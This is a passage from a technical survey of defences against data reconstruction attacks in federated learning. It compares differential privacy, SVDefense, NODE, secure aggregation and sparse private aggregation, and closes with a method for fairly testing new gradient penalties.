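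Differential privacy limits what any attacker can do, however much they know about the defence. An attacker's chance of rebuilding a particular photograph is at most e^ε times what it would be if the photograph were not in the data, plus δ. Ignoring δ, if the chance without the photograph is one in a million, an ε of 0.5 limits it to about 1.6 in a million, while an ε of 10 allows about 2 per cent. If the attacker could already guess the photograph one time in a thousand, an ε of 10 gives no guarantee. The guarantee also weakens with every training round, and when a client holds many similar photographs of one person.

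Small values of ε need a lot of noise. If a client averages the gradients of 100 records, each clipped to length 1, replacing one record can move the average by up to 0.02. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula then requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.19 on every entry. In a ResNet-18, with 11 million entries, the noise vector is about 650 times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient. Averaging over many clients cancels much of the noise, but usually not enough to keep the model accurate.

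Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that two training runs with the same ε but different batch sizes can differ in how often reconstruction succeeds. They go on to say that differential privacy cannot defend against reconstruction, which is too strong, since a small ε does limit the attacker's chance. But it is true that ε does not directly measure how close a reconstruction can get. They prove a bound that does:

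mean squared error ≥ e^(2h/d) / (2πe) · e^(−2I/d)

Here d is the number of values in the data, h is the entropy of the data (how unpredictable it is), and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the update reveals about the data. Each extra unit of information per value lowers the smallest possible error by a factor of about 7. As with the Cramér–Rao bound, this lower limit is zero for a pruned or L1-penalised update without noise.

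Tan and colleagues limit I by adding noise to the training data instead of the update. A model trained on noisy images cannot reveal more about the originals than the noisy images do. The client then has to add noise to 3,072 values per CIFAR-10 image instead of millions of weights.

### Clipping without noise, and noise without enough of it

Clipping alone does not stop reconstruction. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) tested clipping and noise against an attack that recovers text in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*. The attacker is an honest-but-curious client who compares two successive versions of the global model to get the average update, then subtracts their own contribution. The non-zero rows in the gradient of the word-embedding table show which words occurred. The attacker assembles these words into likely sentences, keeps the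 sentences whose gradients fit the update, subtracts those gradients, and repeats the search on what remains.

With 128 film-review sentences from four other clients and a language model of 160 million weights, the attack recovered 100 sentences word for word and produced no false ones. It still recovered 100 with clipping, which only rescales the gradient, because the attack already estimates a scale for each sentence. With Gaussian noise, it recovered no sentences word for word at any level Shrikanth and colleagues tried.

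This is good evidence that noise disrupts attacks that rely on exact gradients, but weaker evidence that the text was safe, because a reconstructed sentence with one wrong word counts as a failure. The attack also accepts a sentence only if its gradient fits within set error limits, which an attacker who expected noise could loosen. Noise without clipping gives no formal privacy guarantee, because nothing limits how much one sentence can change the update.

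Noise can also be too weak to stop an attack. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) attacks clients that use local differential privacy, meaning they clip their gradients and add noise before sending them. A malicious server adds layers to the model that exploit sparsity. In the older design by Fowl and others, 1,024 neurons can each have a gradient entry for all 150,528 pixel values of a photograph. If the client clips this gradient to a length of 10 and the entries are about equal, each is about 0.0008, less than half the noise of 0.002 in the experiment. In the new design, each image affects only one neuron, so a batch of 16 produces at most 2.4 million non-zero entries, and each can be about 0.006, three times the noise.

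The server strengthens the signal further:

- A segmentation network blacks out the background of each photograph, so clipping leaves more of the gradient for the main subject.
- Extra entries whose true gradient is zero show the server how large the noise is.
- The model repeats each bias gradient 500 times, and the server averages the copies.

On batches of 16 ImageNet photographs, the attack reached 28.5 dB, measured against the images with their backgrounds removed, while the five earlier attacks scored 5 to 12 dB.

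The clients nominally had an ε of 10, but the noise was much too small for that guarantee. You and colleagues calculated it as if replacing one of a thousand records could move the gradient by at most 0.02. But the client clips the gradient of the whole batch, so replacing one record could move it by up to 20, which is 10,000 times the noise. The experiment shows the danger of claiming an ε that the noise doesn't support, but it is little evidence about noise calibrated to the actual clipping. The attack also needs a client who accepts a model with conspicuous extra layers. You and colleagues had a reason to choose a setting as weak as an ε of 10, since they cite an earlier system whose accuracy fell by as much as 24 per cent at that setting and 52 per cent at an ε of 1.

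### SVDefense

Luo and colleagues designed SVDefense to change every entry of the update in a way the server cannot reverse, without the loss of accuracy that noise causes. The client treats each layer's update as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered by size. It keeps only as many of the largest components as it needs for their squared sizes to exceed a set share of the total. If the sizes are 10, 4 and 2, their squares are 100, 16 and 4. The first component holds 83 per cent of the total, so a client with a threshold of 80 per cent keeps only that one.

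The threshold varies between clients. Luo and colleagues found that clients whose data came mostly from a few classes leaked more, and that their updates had a few dominant components. They therefore set the threshold to 1 − e^(−βH), where H is the entropy of the components' shares and β is 0.3. With ten equal components, H is 2.3 and the client keeps half of them. When a few components dominate, H is lower and the client keeps a smaller fraction. The client also weights each output channel by the length of its gradient before the decomposition, which shifts the approximation errors towards channels with small gradients.

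The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for single images and one local step. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Defence | Does the attack allow for the defence? | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.9 dB | 0.84 |
| Dual Gradient Pruning | Yes | 21.1 dB | 0.76 |
| Top-k pruning, 90% | Yes | 19.3 dB | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise | No | 12.8 dB | 0.25 |
| SVDefense | Apparently not | 12.5 dB | 0.14 |

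With noise or SVDefense, the reconstructions are hardly closer to the originals than a flat image in the average colour. On spoken keywords, the model's accuracy was 79.9 per cent with SVDefense, 78.0 per cent without a defence and 53.5 per cent with Gaussian noise. Some of SVDefense's gain over the undefended model may come from a change in how the server weights the clients.

The comparison gives SVDefense an advantage because only the pruning methods faced an adapted attack. Luo and colleagues argue that the usual adaptations do not apply, since SVDefense has no untouched entries to find and no hidden random numbers to recover. But SVDefense is still a fixed rule, so an attacker could decompose and truncate the gradient of the guessed image at every step of the search. The client's real image would then fit the shared gradient perfectly, as it does with pruning.

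The client also sends the server its channel weights, which are the exact lengths of each channel's true gradient. A ResNet-18 has about 4,800 convolutional channels, so the attacker gets that many exact numbers about an image with 3,072 pixel values. Each number summarises many gradient entries, so it is hard to say how much they would help the attacker.

SVDefense does not change the gradient of a fully connected layer when a client trains on a single image. That gradient is the layer's errors multiplied by its inputs, so it has only one component, and truncation always keeps at least one. If the layer takes the pixels directly as input, the attacker can recover the image by division. The ResNet-18 in these tests begins with convolutional layers, whose gradients have many components even for one image.

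Luo and colleagues did try one attack that learns the defence. They trained Wu and colleagues' inverter on updates processed by SVDefense, using data distributed like the client's, and it reached 14.3 dB on CIFAR-10. Against Gaussian noise more than three times as strong as in the table, the inverter reached 15.9 dB. SVDefense did better than noise here too, but both defences leaked more to the learned attack than to the ordinary search. Luo and colleagues consider an attacker with such data unrealistic, although Wu and colleagues' tests suggest that a few hundred similar images can be enough.

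### NODE

NODE (Near Orthogonal Gradient Projection), introduced in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, adds noise in proportion to the gradient. Noise of a fixed size swamps the small gradients late in training. NODE works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector with one number for each entry of the gradient g.
2. Remove the part of it that points along g, so that the rest is at right angles to g.
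3. Rescale the noise so that the sum of gradient and noise has a fixed cosine similarity α with g, and send that sum.

With α = 0.1, the noise is about ten times as long as the gradient. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for several values of α against CI-Net, the strongest of the five attacks in the paper.

| Setting | Length of noise relative to gradient | Test accuracy | SSIM of CI-Net's reconstructions |
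|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 91.2% | 0.99 |
| α = 0.7 | 1.0 | 91.2% | 0.96 |
| α = 0.3 | 3.2 | 90.7% | 0.56 |
| α = 0.2 | 4.9 | 90.3% | 0.24 |
| α = 0.1 | 9.9 | 89.3% | 0.08 |

NODE gave higher accuracy and a lower SSIM than ordinary clipping and noise, which reached 85.1 per cent accuracy and an SSIM of 0.29 at the stronger of two settings. On chest X-rays, NODE with α = 0.1 lowered the SSIM from 0.95 to 0.06, while accuracy fell from 91.2 to 89.3 per cent.

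Making the noise perpendicular to the gradient probably matters much less than the scaling. In a space with 11 million dimensions, random noise is already almost perpendicular to any given vector. Even when the noise is ten times as long as the gradient, the part that Step 2 removes is typically only about 0.3 per cent of the gradient's length.

The paper also states that NODE has the same differential privacy budget as ordinary clipping and noise, provided that no single record's gradient is much longer than the average. This cannot be right for the algorithm as described, because every update is exactly 1/α times as long as the true gradient. Two datasets whose gradients differ in length therefore give updates of different lengths, and a server could tell them apart with certainty, which differential privacy does not allow. A server that knows α can also calculate the true gradient's length,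 although the direction is still hidden.

How well the noise hides the gradient's direction depends on the size of the model. An attacker only considers gradients that some image could produce, and small changes to a CIFAR-10 image can move the gradient in at most 3,072 independent directions. Only a small part of random noise in 11 million dimensions lies in those directions. For α = 0.1, that part is about a sixth as long as the gradient for one image, and about two thirds as long for a batch of 16. This rough calculation only holds near the real image, and a search that starts from a random image may never get that close. But it suggests that the same α protects a large model less than a small one, and single images less than batches. If a client's gradient barely changed between rounds, a server could also average 100 updates and reduce the total noise to about the length of the gradient.

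The paper describes five standard attacks but no adaptation of any of them to NODE. The results for both NODE and SVDefense come from their designers. Given what happened to Soteria and PRECODE, an independent adaptive attack would test either method much better than its current scores do.

### Hiding updates from the server

Cryptography limits who can read the update without changing it, so the model trains as accurately as before. In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on secret random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If one client's entry is 0.3, another's is 0.5 and the secret number is 0.8, the server receives 1.1 and −0.3. Neither number reveals anything by itself, but their sum equals the sum of the original entries.

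Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but the server still sees the sum of the updates, and so does every client through the new model. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues works on this sum, and they conclude that secure aggregation alone does not guarantee privacy.

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. It handles clients that drop out of a round more easily than secure aggregation does, but *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* reports that it can multiply communication by 10 to 100 and computation by similar factors. Whoever decrypts the sum can still try to reconstruct data from it.

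A lower-overhead option is to encrypt only the entries that reveal most. Encrypting the largest entries generally worked well against gradient matching, though no choice of entries was best against every attack. This resembles the opposite of pruning, because the server cannot read the large entries, although they still contribute to training. A client that uses an L1 penalty sends mainly large entries, so selective encryption would have to cover most of what it sends.

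Some designs try to avoid the drawbacks of both encryption and noise by changing what clients share. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose HyperFL++ in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*. Each client keeps its final classifier and a vector private, and shares only the weights of a second network that uses the vector to generate the rest of the model. An adaptive attacker would have to search for the private parts along with the image, much as attackers did for PRECODE's hidden random numbers.

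### Sparse updates in a private system

Sparsity is hard to combine with ordinary secure aggregation, where every client has to send the same entries so that the random numbers hiding the values cancel. Clients that prune by size keep different entries, and sending the positions of those entries openly can reveal information about their data even if the values are secret. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) addresses this with Clover, a system that uses sparsity only to save bandwidth and relies on other mechanisms for privacy.

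Clover uses three servers run by different organisations. Each client keeps only the k largest entries of its update and splits their values and positions into random-looking pieces, one set for each server, so no server can read them alone. The servers together put the hidden values in the right places and add up the clients' updates. Each server also adds its own noise to the total before anyone sees it, which gives the trained model a differential privacy guarantee.

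Adding noise to the total instead of to each update leaves much less noise in the average update. In the earlier example, if 100 clients each add enough noise for ε = 0.5 to their own updates, the noise in the average is about 65 times the maximum length of a clipped gradient. If the noise is added once, after aggregation, it is about 6.5 times that length, but the clients have to trust that the servers will not pool their pieces.

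Xu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of standard differentially private training with a trusted server and no pruning. Summing 100 updates of 100,000 entries each, with 1 per cent of entries non-zero, took up to 12,041 times less server computation than a general-purpose cryptographic method. Checks against a server that breaks the protocol multiplied communication between servers by about 2.7 and running time by up to 3.7.

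An L1 penalty could replace pruning in such a system, but the number of non-zero entries would then vary between clients, and that number could itself leak information. Each client would have to trim its update, or pad it with zeros, to a fixed number of entries, k. The privacy guarantee would still come from the noise and the split between servers.

### How to test a new penalty

A fair test of an L1 penalty on the update, or of any similar penalty, has four parts:

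1. *Show that the attack works without the penalty.* Attack the same model and batch size with λ = 0, and report the result next to the score of a flat image in the average colour.
2. *Adapt the attack to the penalty.* For a single step, add λ back to the surviving entries and use the zeros as limits on the rest. For several steps, simulate the penalised training on the guessed images. Then feed the client's real images into the attack. In a single step the mismatch should be zero, and if it is not, the attack does not model the defence correctly. Train an inverter on penalised updates as well.
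3. *Vary the penalty strength.* Start with a λ that barely changes the update and increase it until the model stops learning, retuning the attack each time. NODE's table does this for α, though with an attack that ignores the defence. A single setting would miss reversals like the one in split learning.
4. *Report accuracy beside each leakage score.* Train the model to completion at every λ, and give the average reconstruction score, the score of the worst-protected image and the share of entries that are not zero.

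The same experiment should include top-k pruning with the same number of surviving entries, and clipping with noise at a stated ε and δ. If pruning gives the same accuracy and leakage as the penalty, the penalty only makes training more complicated. If noise matches the penalty on both, noise is the better choice, because its guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.
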